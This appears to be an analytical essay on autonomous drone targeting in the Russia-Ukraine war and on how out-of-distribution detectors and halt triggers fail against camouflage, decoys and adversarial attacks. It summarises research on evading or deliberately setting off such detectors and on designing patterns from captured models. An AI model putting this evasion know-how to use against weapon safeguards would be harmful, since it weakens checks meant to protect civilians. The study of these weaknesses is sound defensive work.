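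Machine vision on the drone removes the need for a link during the final approach. The pilot picks a target from outside the jammer's range, and the software steers from there. CSIS reports, based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, that this raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* found that neither side was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. Trench Art dates large-scale AI targeting on short-range FPV drones to 2025, and on "middle strike" drones to 2026. The change may have come in the second half of 2025, or the definitions of AI targeting may differ between the two sources.

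Russia moved the same way. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. A halt trigger on such a drone could break off an attack but could not send anyone a request for authorisation. Bondar adds that Russia keeps developing the V2U despite the civilian casualties it has caused.

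*Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, October 2026) reported that the larger Gerans could navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. On 2 December, Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser who had warned about decoy missiles on Shaheds, said that two electronic warfare "domes" over Kyiv blocked drones that relied on GPS or radio control, but not autonomous ones. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes him as saying that the autonomous drones now hit the city practically at random. That day's attack killed at least nine people. If he is right, jamming has made Russia's strikes less accurate but has not stopped them.

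A weapon that steers by camera gives its enemy a reason to change what the camera records. The striped trucks of May 2026, and the swirling pattern that soon followed, fit this sequence. Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab expects such tricks to become common as software takes over more of the pilots' work. Some visual tricks came earlier, though. The tyres on bombers date from 2023, and RFE/RL notes that Russia had also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to lure missiles. An image-based OOD detector would have been useless against the jamming of Excalibur, but it matters much more now that software uses images to choose or follow targets.

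### How long an advantage lasts

Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at RUSI, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary". Others have estimated how quickly each side adapts. CEPA, a US policy institute, quotes Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the research organisation CNA, on how long the full cycle of new drones and new defences takes. *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (Blais, 2026) gives the average time needed to develop a countermeasure. RUSI's *Mass Precision Strike*, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), estimates how often a drone's software, sensors and radios need updating, and Breaking Defense reports a similar estimate from Ukrainian and NATO experts at a conference. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* (September 2026) gives the Ukrainian military's view.

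| Who | What they estimate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Patt, 2024 | Peak effectiveness of a new weapon | About 2 weeks |
| Bendett | Cycle of new drones and defences | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Blais, 2026 | Average time to develop a countermeasure | 6 weeks |
| RUSI, 2024 | Interval between necessary drone updates | 6 to 12 weeks |
| Conference experts | Interval between necessary upgrades | About 8 weeks |
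| Ukraine's military, 2026 | Time between changes in battlefield technology | A few months |

These are experts' impressions rather than counts, and they mostly concern drones, radios and jammers. Camouflage could change faster, because a crew can repaint a truck in a day, while a new radio needs parts and a factory.

### Battlefield images and retraining

The Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, trained models early in 2022 on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. This first training data lost much of its value within months, as Russian forces left northern Ukraine and vehicles stopped moving freely in most areas. The team had to switch to drone footage, in which angles, resolution and object size vary far more. This was natural shift in the sense used here because, although an enemy caused it, the Russians didn't retreat to fool the models.

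According to CSIS, the team wrote new labelling rules that cover factors such as resolution and season, and volunteers and companies helped with the labelling. A separate validation set shares no content with the training set and includes tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Developers train small models for particular kinds of footage because these have proved more accurate than a single large one. They retrain often as decoys and camouflage change. The validation set is closer to the real problem than a benchmark of fog and blur, since an enemy chose much of the camouflage in it, but it can include only camouflage that somebody has already detected.

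On 12 March 2026, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov opened the data to Ukraine's allies, giving developers much wider access. The data included millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, an official explained that developers submit their code to a secure platform, which trains the model without letting them copy the images. Resilience Media sees this as a shift from giving one company historical data to giving many companies nearly current data.

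Ukrainian firms can also use Brave1 Dataroom, which the ministry and its partners built with the US software company Palantir. It includes visual and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shaheds, taken by different sensors in different weather. More than 100 companies had access by June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry wants to put computer vision on every front-line drone as soon as possible.

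More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones record many terabytes of video a day, but a developer who works for the National Guard told Euromaidan Press (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*) that labelling, cleaning and training always take the most time and money. People can also label only what they notice. If neither the analyst nor the annotation software finds a truck under a net, the truck enters the training set as background, and retraining on that image teaches the next model to ignore trucks under nets.

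### How often a recogniser is out of date

Suppose an enemy introduces a new countermeasure every T days, each replacing the last, and the other side takes τ days to adapt its recogniser to each one. If τ is less than T, the recogniser is out of date for a fraction τ/T of the time. If τ is at least T, it is always out of date.

Recovery starts when the first truck appears in new paint and ends when a corrected model is running on the drones. In between, people have to notice the change, collect and label images, train and test a model, and install it. CSIS reports that the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone and then updates every station remotely. The table uses that week, which covers only part of the process, as the fastest plausible recovery and adds two slower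 assumptions. For the interval between countermeasures, it uses Bendett's shortest figure, Blais's average and Bendett's longest.

| Recovery time, τ | T = 2 weeks | T = 6 weeks | T = 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 17% | 8% |
| 3 weeks | Always | 50% | 23% |
| 6 weeks | Always | Always | 46% |

Installing updates on a fixed schedule can add a long wait before a fix reaches units. Suppose engineers need a week to prepare a fix, but units install updates only every eight weeks, the interval the conference experts gave. A countermeasure then works for between one and nine weeks, depending on when it appears. If a new countermeasure appears every six weeks, the recogniser is out of date about 74% of the time, compared with 17% if units install each fix as soon as it is ready.

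The model measures time rather than failed attacks, and it can overstate the problem because a new paint takes a while to spread. If crews repaint their trucks at an even pace over six weeks and the fix arrives after one, only about one truck in twelve, on average, has the paint during that week, and the recogniser can still find the unpainted ones. The model can also understate the problem, because it assumes that recovery is complete. In the Dutch camouflage study, the best retraining recovered less than half of the lost performance.

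An OOD detector's threshold goes out of date as well. Suppose the scores of ordinary vehicles follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and engineers set the threshold at 1.645 for a false alarm rate of 5%. Over the summer, most vehicles get anti-drone nets, and the mean rises to 1. The detector now flags 26% of ordinary vehicles. Raising the threshold to 2.645 returns the rate to 5%, but the detector then misses a decoy that scores 2, which it would have flagged at the old threshold.

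Retraining the recogniser doesn't solve this, because it changes the features from which many detectors compute their scores. The class averages of a Mahalanobis detector and the stored examples of a kNN detector come from the old model, so engineers have to recompute them and then set a new threshold. To set it, they need ordinary images they did not use in training, and few of these will show the new conditions at first. If they have 100 and set the threshold so that five score above it, the actual false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

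### Selection without knowledge of the model

An enemy can get past a detector without knowing anything about how it works. Suppose an army sets out 100 decoys, five of each of 20 designs. The other side's halt trigger flags 19 of the designs, or 95% of the decoys, and its operators call off those attacks after a second look. Only the twentieth design draws fire, so the decoy crews rebuild the destroyed decoys and, each week, replace half of those that drew no fire with more of the twentieth design.

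| Weeks of selection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decoys the trigger flags | 95% | 48% | 24% | 12% | 6% | 3% |

The flag rate falls towards zero even though the detector and its threshold stay the same. An engineer who repeated the original test, with equal numbers of all 20 designs, would still measure 95%.

Real results would be noisier, but the crews could probably still identify the best design by counting craters. Suppose a decoy of the twentieth design has a 30% chance of drawing an attack in a given week, because drones don't find every decoy. A decoy of any other design has a 2% chance, because operators sometimes approve an attack despite a flag. If the crews kept five copies of each design in place for four weeks, the twentieth would draw six attacks on average and each other design would draw 0.4.

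To do this, the enemy has to see which decoys drew fire and know each one's design. It also needs some assurance that drones passed over all the designs, since the crews learn nothing from a decoy that no drone saw. Placing different designs near each other would help. The enemy doesn't need a captured drone, the recogniser's code or the detector's threshold, or even to know that a detector exists. If operators approve most flagged attacks anyway, the designs will draw fire at similar rates and selection will be slower, but in that case the halt trigger is preventing few attacks.

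Armies already learn this way, copying what works and avoiding what fails. Secret said that Russian drones began to avoid his unit's position after Russia lost control of some there, which required only a record of where they had failed. Bondar describes a similar pattern in Russian drone procurement, where volunteers and civilian engineers try many designs and the state pays to mass-produce those that work in combat. Neither case involves decoys or an OOD detector.

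Selection has a less predictable effect on camouflage. Crews will keep whatever paint is on the trucks that come back. A truck can come back because the recogniser missed it, because the recogniser labelled it as something harmless, or because a flag stopped the attack. The flag rate could therefore rise or fall, depending on which of these the paint causes most often.

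## Enemies who evade the detector or set it off on purpose

An enemy can benefit from either kind of mistake an OOD detector makes. If the detector misses a decoy, the other side uses up a missile destroying some plywood. If it flags a real truck, the attack stops and the truck may get away. The table shows which score helps the enemy, assuming that a flag halts the attack until a human authorises it again.

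| Countermeasure | What the enemy wants | OOD score that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy meant to draw fire | The attack goes ahead | Low |
| Decoy meant to waste an operator's time | A halt and a second look | High |
| Odd paint on a real truck | A miss or a halt | High, if the recogniser still draws a box |
| Net, branches or thermal cover on a real vehicle | No box | None, or high if a box remains |
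| Army truck made up as a civilian one | A confident, harmless label | Low |
| Jammed video, with the recogniser on the ground | A halt that nobody can answer | High |
| False position signal | An error that nobody notices | Low |

The same army will often want both, with low scores for its decoys and high ones for its working trucks.

### Deliberate halts and civilians

A halt trigger is partly meant to protect people whose vehicles the recogniser was not trained on. A fire engine that the recogniser labels "truck" may look strange enough for the detector to flag it, and an operator who looks at the picture can call off the attack. But an army truck painted with stripes may get the same score, and the detector cannot distinguish a strange civilian vehicle from a strange military one.

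Suppose a recogniser labels 100 vehicles a day as army trucks, of which 96 are army trucks and four are civilian vehicles. The detector flags 5% of the army trucks and three of the four civilian vehicles. Operators get about eight flags a day, and three of them (38%) are for civilian vehicles. The enemy then paints half its trucks, and the detector flags 90% of the painted ones. Operators now get about 49 flags a day, and still only three of them (6%) are for civilian vehicles.

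If the operators have time for only 20 reviews and the other halts lapse, 29 attacks end without a decision, about 27 of them on army trucks. The enemy gained that protection by using paint. The attacking army may respond by raising the threshold, or the operators may start to approve flagged attacks out of habit, since nearly all of them are on real targets. Either response puts the three civilian vehicles back in danger, although the enemy did nothing to them.

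The rule for unanswered flags involves the same conflict. A weapon that breaks off when nobody answers spares both the fire engine and the striped truck, while one that continues may destroy both. The more often the enemy exploits a rule of breaking off, the harder commanders will find it to accept. Civilians can't solve this by marking their vehicles, because soldiers could copy any marking that reliably stopped attacks.

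An army truck disguised as a civilian one harms civilians in a different way. The recogniser labels it harmless and the detector finds nothing unusual, so the system doesn't halt. But once the side using the system discovers the trick, it has a reason to distrust the "civilian" label, even when it is correct.

### A wrong label with an ordinary score

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) defines the two basic attacks on a detector. The attacker can alter an ordinary input until its score passes the threshold, or alter an OOD input until its score falls below it. On a battlefield, the first attack would let an enemy halt the system on purpose. Both definitions limit the size of the change, and neither refers to the label.

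An attacker who wants a particular wrong label and no flag has to pursue two goals at once. The usual approach is to add them together and minimise the sum:

L(x′, t) + β s(x′), with x′ in C

Here x′ is the altered input, and C is the set of versions the attacker can produce. L is small when the recogniser confidently gives x′ the attacker's target label t, s is the OOD score, and β is the weight the attacker puts on avoiding a flag. If β is zero, the attacker ignores the detector. If β is too large, the attacker gets an ordinary-looking input that the recogniser still gives its original label. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses this form for an attacker who will accept any wrong label, and adds a separate term for each of two detection scores.

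The two-feature example from earlier shows what an attacker must do to achieve the second goal. Trucks cluster around (6, 2) and tanks around (2, 6), and the detector flags any input with a Mahalanobis score above 6. The attacker starts with a typical truck at (6, 2) and wants it labeled "tank".

| Goal | Distance to move |
|---|---|
| A flag, with any label | Just under 2.5, in any direction |
| The label "tank" | 2.8, towards the tanks |
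| The label "tank" and no Mahalanobis flag | 3.2, towards the tanks |
| The label "tank" and no flag from Mahalanobis or MSP | 4.0, towards the tanks |

The label changes halfway between the two clusters, where the Mahalanobis score is 8, so the detector flags a truck that has only just been labelled a "tank". Moving the truck a little further towards the tank cluster lowers the score to 6. MSP increases the distance the enemy has to move it, because MSP flags low-confidence labels. The detectors therefore make a wrong label harder to achieve undetected, but they don't rule it out. Of the four goals, setting off the detector takes the smallest change, and that change can be in any direction.

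Real attackers can change features only indirectly, by altering pixels or paint. Without access to the recogniser, they can't easily predict how the features will change.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists will try only to change the label, but the resulting input may still escape the detector by luck. MSP is especially vulnerable to this, because an attack that makes the recogniser confident of a wrong label also lowers the MSP score.

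Other attackers can see results but not the model. If they have a working drone whose memory they can't read, they can show it altered pictures, record the resulting boxes and flags, and keep the changes that help. On a battlefield they may see only which vehicles the drones attacked, which is enough for the blind trial and error described in the last section. If a drone dives at a truck and turns away at the last moment, the crew may also suspect that something about the truck stopped the attack, though they can't tell a flag from a lost link.

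An attacker with a copy of the recogniser can avoid most of the guesswork by computing the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each pixel to reduce the sum above. A copy of the detector also helps, but Borji's experiments suggest that an attacker can manage without one.

### Borji's experiments

Most attacks on image classifiers cause a wrong label with a change too small to see. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, instead made large, visible changes to an image without changing the model's original label. The program repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the model's confidence in that label, and pushed the image away from the original whenever it came too close. The main tests used CIFAR-10 photographs and a standard network, ResNet-18.

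In a pilot, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered photographs, which are tiny and hard to make out, but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones. They chose "cannot tell" for 83% of the most heavily altered photographs. The network gave all of these their original label with a confidence of about 1.0.

Borji then set several detectors to a false alarm rate of 5%. MSP and energy flagged none of the altered images, and a kNN detector that compares only the direction of feature vectors also flagged none. Mahalanobis flagged all of them, compared with 70% of real OOD photographs of house numbers.

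In the next test, the attacker added the Mahalanobis score to the sum they were minimising. The table shows the results as β, the weight on that score, increased.

| Weight, β | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that kept their label | 100% | 100% | 99% | 77% | 16% |
| Flagged by Mahalanobis | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged by MSP | 0% | 0% | 7% | 34% | 9% |

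With a tiny weight, the Mahalanobis detector went from catching everything to catching nothing, and the images stayed just as far from the originals. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted to different data from the same network, also flagged none of them. The attacker therefore needed the recogniser and had to know the type of detector, but did not need the detector's averages and covariances. Variants of Mahalanobis, including ones that used an earlier layer of the network, also failed once the attacker targeted two layers together.

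One variant had seemed to resist the attack. Borji found that its threshold came from the same images used to fit the variant, and that its real false alarm rate was 77%, so it was flagging nearly everything.

These images are a machine-made counterpart to the plywood truck. A decoy of this kind would be a shape that the recogniser confidently labels a launcher but no person would mistake for one. An operator who looked at it would reject it at once, so a halt would be useful, but nobody is asked to look unless the detector flags it. The experiment didn't test whether a real vehicle could be disguised as something else.

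The images transferred poorly between models, which helps the defender. Using networks trained on ImageNet, Borji made images for ResNet-152 and tested them on VGG-16, which has a different design. VGG-16 gave only 10 to 13% of them the original label when the change was one of the smaller sizes tested, and none when it was the largest. On CIFAR-10, between 23% and 50% transferred between the two main networks, and on handwritten digits more than 90% did. Transfer became rarer as the pictures became more complex, and military imagery is probably closer to ImageNet than to handwritten digits. An enemy without a copy of the recogniser could therefore find such a decoy very hard to make.

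### When evasion costs the attacker something

Kalita and Singh (2026) report a better result for the defender in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* Their check makes six slightly altered copies of each image, for example by rotating or blurring it, and measures how much the label and confidence change. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers by changing each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness steps, and varied how much weight the attack gave to passing the check.

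| Weight on passing the check | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC for spotting attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

An AUROC of 0.09 means the attacked images usually looked steadier than the clean ones. But by then hardly any of them had a wrong label, so the attacker had evaded the check and gained almost nothing. Doubling the permitted change raised the 6% only to 9%. A sensible attacker would choose something like the middle row, where most attacks still work and the check is not much better than guessing. Kalita and Singh did not try stronger attacks on the check and do not claim it is robust.

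Evasion took almost no effort in Borji's test but a lot of effort in Kalita and Singh's. The two tests used different detectors and also set different limits on the attacker. Borji required large changes and set no upper limit, whereas Kalita and Singh allowed only changes that are hard to see, a restriction that a crew with a paint sprayer has no reason to follow.

Gursoy and Mansard's TriScore detector combines three signals: the energy score, a measure of how close the image is to getting a different label, and a check of whether the prediction stays the same after mirroring and cropping. Against attackers who ignored the detector, it had a higher average AUROC than each of 15 other detectors on all four networks. The result doesn't show how well it would do against an attacker who targeted all three signals. Such an attacker would have more to do, as in the two-feature example, but Borji's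 attacker evaded detectors on two layers at once.

### Attacks on scores since 2022

Researchers have known for years that OOD detectors fail under direct attack. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked a range of detectors for CIFAR-10, using eight sets of OOD images. They changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 steps, about 3% of the full range, so the pictures looked much the same. The table gives AUROC.

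| Detector | No attack | Ordinary images altered | OOD images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ATOM, an earlier defence | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD, their own defence | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The second column of figures corresponds to deliberate halts and the third to hidden OOD objects. An AUROC of 0.000 means that practically every altered OOD image looked more ordinary to the detector than every altered ordinary image. Mahalanobis, which had the best score in the study without an attack, fell to the worst possible score under attack. ATOM's training included altered OOD images but not altered ordinary ones, so an attacker could still set it off easily.

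ATD trains a separate network to tell ordinary images from OOD ones, and includes attacked versions of both in the training. It was by far the most robust detector in the study, but its score of 0.693 means that it still rated an attacked ordinary image as stranger than an attacked OOD one nearly a third of the time.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also showed that a detector can perform well when somebody attacks the recogniser but badly when somebody attacks the detector itself. They tested another earlier defence, OSAD. Attacking the label cut classification accuracy to 42% but left the detector's AUROC at 0.81. Attacking the detector's score left accuracy at 78% but cut the AUROC to 0.54. OSAD's designers had tested it only with the first kind of attack, so their results made the detector look more robust than it was.

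### Defences from 2025 and 2026

HALO trains the recogniser on attacked images of both kinds, with separate terms for accuracy and for detection. On the OpenOOD datasets, its AUROC was on average higher than the next best method's by 3 points without an attack, 9 when attackers forced flags, 7 when they hid OOD images, and 5 when they did both. The comparison is fair because Lyons Keenan and colleagues aimed these attacks at detection itself, but a detector can outperform other methods and still be unreliable.

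Training on attacked images tends to leave a network so sensitive that a tiny change to its weights sharply increases its errors, according to Li, Chang and Chen (2025). Their paper, *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, uses sharpness-aware training, which looks for the nearby weights that give the worst errors, then adjusts the network to do better there. This makes the features more stable, and a kNN score then measures how strange each input is.

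Smoothing needs no retraining. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) make 25 copies of each image, add random noise to each, and take the median of the 25 scores. An attacker then has to move most of the scores instead of one. They also measure the spread of the scores, because scores tend to vary less for ordinary images than for OOD images.

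The table compares three defences on CIFAR-10, all with changes of up to 8 of 255 steps. The OOD images and networks differ between studies, so small differences in their results mean little.

| Defence | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Did the attacker target the defence's own score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATD, 2022 | 0.94 | 0.69 with both kinds of image altered | Yes |
| Sharpness-aware training, 2025 | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.96, depending on the attack | No |
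| Smoothing, 2026 | 0.85 | 0.57 for forced flags, 0.54 for hidden OOD images | Partly |

Sharpness-aware training appears to work best by far, but its results come from the easiest test. Li, Chang and Chen used five standard attacks that target the label, and they describe none that target the OOD score. Two further attacks, which they called adaptive, adjust their step size rather than their target. An undefended Mahalanobis detector still scored 0.74 under one of the five attacks, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues reduced theirs to zero. The networks were different, but such a large gap suggests that Li, Chang and Chen's 2025 attacks were much weaker against the detector. Sharpness-aware training may be a real improvement, but somebody would have to attack its kNN score to find out.

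The same study shows how narrow a trained defence can be. When the team trained with a different common attack, AUROC was 0.95 against one type of attack but only about 0.60 against two others, and 0.60 on unattacked images.

The figures for smoothing are worse but more informative. Stoica and colleagues attacked the unsmoothed score, which fell to 0.26 for forced flags and 0.04 for hidden images when it had no protection. They also attacked the smoothed score directly, which did less damage, but they used only five noisy copies and half the permitted change. Smoothing clearly improves on no defence, but 0.54 is barely better than guessing.

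The noise also makes the detector worse when nobody is attacking it. With a quarter of the noise, AUROC without an attack rose to 0.91, but it fell to 0.19 when attackers hid OOD images. With two and a half times the noise, AUROC was 0.59 without an attack and 0.50 with one. An army has to choose a noise level before it knows how often the enemy will attack the detector.

### Can soldiers with paint do any of this?

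These attackers control every pixel and adjust each image separately. A soldier painting camouflage can do neither, and dust would hide a change of 8 brightness steps. An AUROC of zero therefore reflects what is possible with complete control and should not be read as a forecast for the battlefield.

Attackers without a copy of the model also did much worse in these studies. Azizmalayeri and colleagues designed their changes on other detectors and then tried them on ATD, whose AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.93 with both kinds of image altered. Stoica and colleagues report that attackers who could only observe results could not reliably weaken smoothing within the usual limit on pixel changes. They succeeded only with much larger changes, so the result is less reassuring against an enemy who uses paint, which can change an image that much.

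But a laboratory can design the pattern for soldiers and send them a stencil, as long as it has a model to work on. It may get one from captured drones, such as the V2Us that Ukrainian technicians examined. A drone's makers can encrypt the model or have the drone erase it, but either safeguard may fail after a crash. If the enemy does extract the model, poor transfer between models no longer protects the drones' operators, because every other drone with the same software carries the same model until the next update.

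An enemy can also design attacks using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but the evidence conflicts on whether such attacks work against other models. Borji's images mostly failed on a second ImageNet network, while the computer-designed camouflage of Fang and colleagues also worked on recognisers it was not designed for. This is probably because Borji's images depend on peculiarities of one network, whereas the camouflage imitates the background and so removes cues that all recognisers use. An enemy with only a public model would do better to hide a truck than to build a strange object that the detector mistakes for one. Both might be easier if the drone maker retrained a public model on military images, since some of the original features would remain.

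Strike footage is less precise but easy to get. Both sides publish videos of their attacks, and crews know which of their own vehicles survived. A laboratory could use these records to choose which patterns to develop further.

The best support for the objection is that physical tests are few and modest. Fang and colleagues, for example, measured the recogniser's confidence in their indoor test, not an OOD score. Making a pattern that produces a wrong label and also keeps the OOD score low, from every side and in changing light, is harder than the task they tested.

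The objection is therefore strong against attacks in which a real vehicle has to pass as some other ordinary object, or a strange object has to pass as a vehicle, but it has little force against other kinds. Without a gradient or a captured drone, a carpenter can get a low score by building a good copy of a truck. A crew can likewise get a high score with stripes, tyres or a tarpaulin in an unusual colour, provided the recogniser still draws a box.

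An army could make a captured drone less useful to the enemy by fielding several recognisers of different designs, because a pattern tuned to one would often fail on the rest. This would help against attacks like Borji's, but not against a plywood truck that all of them classify as a real truck.

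## What can be proved when an enemy chooses the inputs

Researchers can test a detector only against attacks that somebody has thought of. A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including ones nobody has tried, so its value in war depends on whether the enemy can violate those assumptions.

### When no detector can succeed

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether a learner that sees only ordinary data can learn to detect whatever OOD data it meets later. In their model, a share α of the inputs in use is OOD, and the learner knows neither α nor the OOD distribution. Leaving aside mistakes between known classes, the risk of a detection rule h is

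R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is the false alarm rate and R_out is the share of OOD inputs that the rule passes. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as you like to the lowest risk any available rule could reach, given enough training data, for every pair of distributions under consideration.

Suppose 20% of ordinary images and 50% of OOD images fall into a shared set, within which nothing distinguishes them, and the rest are easy to tell apart. If α is the proportion of images that are OOD, passing the shared images gives a risk of 0.5α, and flagging them gives 0.2(1 − α). Passing is better if α is 0.1 (0.05 against 0.18), but flagging is better if α is 0.6 (0.08 against 0.30). The training data contain only ordinary images, so they look the same in both cases. However much training data it has, the learner picks the same rule for both cases and does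 badly in one of them.

Fang, Li and colleagues express this as a condition that any learnable problem must meet:

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h)

In the example, the right-hand side is zero, because a rule that passes everything has no false alarms and a rule that flags everything has no misses. The left-hand side is above zero for every α between 0 and 1, so the condition fails. The total variation limit caps how well the best detector can do against decoys. Under this result, a learner may also be unable to find the best detector, because the right choice depends on the number of decoys, which the enemy chooses.

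AUROC doesn't depend on α, but switching to it doesn't remove the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. The ranking that best separates ordinary inputs from one OOD distribution may not be the best for another, and the learner has to fix its ranking before the OOD distribution is known.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detecting OOD inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with ordinary inputs. The result holds for learners that may use any rule and take as many samples as they need. Any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and OOD inputs could lie in any of them.

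They also found conditions under which detection works. If every OOD input is more than a fixed distance τ from every ordinary one, a learner can accept any input within τ of a training image and flag everything else. It then misses no OOD inputs, and its false alarms become rarer as the training images cover more of the ordinary inputs. This is close to the kNN detector with k = 1. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may do well partly because benchmark data have such convenient properties. For example, images of house numbers are far from photographs of trucks. A decoy builder tries to reduce the distance between the decoy and the real object.

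For standard neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result is no help in practice because even a greyscale image of ten by ten pixels has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions. Fang, Li and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm".

### Abstaining on a batch of inputs

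A learner can get a stronger guarantee by checking whether a label is safe to give instead of whether an input is unusual. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the learner n labelled examples from an ordinary distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs. The learner produces a recogniser h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and rejects everything outside S. The enemy may know h, the training data and the algorithm, and may choose any test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind spammers who cover an image with a large coloured rectangle, which is closer to zebra stripes than to faint noise.

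The proof assumes that the true labelling rule f stays the same and belongs to a known class of rules with VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line it is 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

Suppose a recogniser measures only a vehicle's length, and a vehicle is a launcher if and only if its length falls between two unknown limits. The ten training vehicles include launchers of 10 to 12 metres and other vehicles of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 15 metres. The recogniser h therefore labels anything from 10 to 12 metres a launcher. Launchers can actually be 9.5 to 14 metres long, and the enemy now fields some of 13 to 13.5 metres.

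The algorithm, Rejectron, searches for another interval that agrees with h on every training vehicle but disagrees with it on more than a share ε (here 20%) of the test batch. The interval from 9 to 13.5 metres fits the training data and disagrees with h on five of the ten test vehicles. Rejectron rejects all the lengths on which the two intervals disagree, then searches again among the remaining vehicles. Every interval that fits the training data now agrees with h on those vehicles, so Rejectron stops.

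| Test vehicles | Number | Label from h | Truth | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 m | 2 | Not a launcher | Not a launcher | Not a launcher |
| 9 m | 1 | Not a launcher | Not a launcher | Rejected |
| 10 to 12 m | 3 | Launcher | Launcher | Launcher |
| 13 to 13.5 m | 4 | Not a launcher | Launcher | Rejected |

Rejectron prevents all four of the wrong labels that h would have given the ten vehicles, but it also rejects one vehicle needlessly. If the batch had held only one long launcher, the other interval would have disagreed with h on two vehicles, which is not more than 20%, and Rejectron would have accepted the wrong label. The algorithm reacts to clusters, so it works best against an enemy who repeats a successful trick. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters, repeating many times the ones that a recogniser got wrong. A variant of Rejectron that ignores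 labels kept accuracy high and rejected mostly those letters.

The proof has two halves. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, the true rule f would itself be a candidate that fits the training data and disagrees with h often enough, so the algorithm would not have stopped. As for needless rejections, Rejectron never rejects a training example, and it runs for at most 1/ε rounds. A set built from so few simple rules that includes all n training examples will probably include nearly all new examples from P as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever batch the enemy chooses, the share of wrong labels and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are each at most

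ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

For intervals and a δ of 5%, the bound is 21% with a thousand training examples and 2.7% with a hundred thousand. It exceeds 100% with the ten vehicles above, so that example illustrates only the steps. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, which is small for a neural network, reducing the bound to 10% requires about 4.6 million labelled examples and as many test inputs, whereas the Dutch camouflage study had 360 training photographs.

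No algorithm could improve much on this guarantee in general. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes the errors and rejections together must be at least on the order of √(d/min(m, n)), where m is the number of test inputs. A small batch of test inputs therefore weakens the guarantee, however much training data an army has.

Rejectron also has to find the best-fitting rule in the class repeatedly, which can be very slow. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first efficient algorithms for some basic classes, such as rules that divide inputs with a flat boundary. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) adds a method that fits a polynomial to the labelled data and then filters the test inputs.

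### How the batch guarantee fits a battlefield

Paint and nets cause covariate shift, so they fit the assumption about labels fairly well. The hypothesis class must also contain a rule that labels both plain and striped trucks correctly.

The theorem doesn't cover convincing decoys, because they break its assumption that each input has one true label. Suppose the enemy sets up plywood launchers 11 metres long. Every interval that fits the training data includes 11 metres, so Rejectron finds no disagreement and accepts all the decoys as launchers.

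Goldwasser and colleagues also show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, both in training and in use, no learner can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η. With an η of 4%, that limit could be about 20%. An enemy can push η far higher with cheap plywood decoys.

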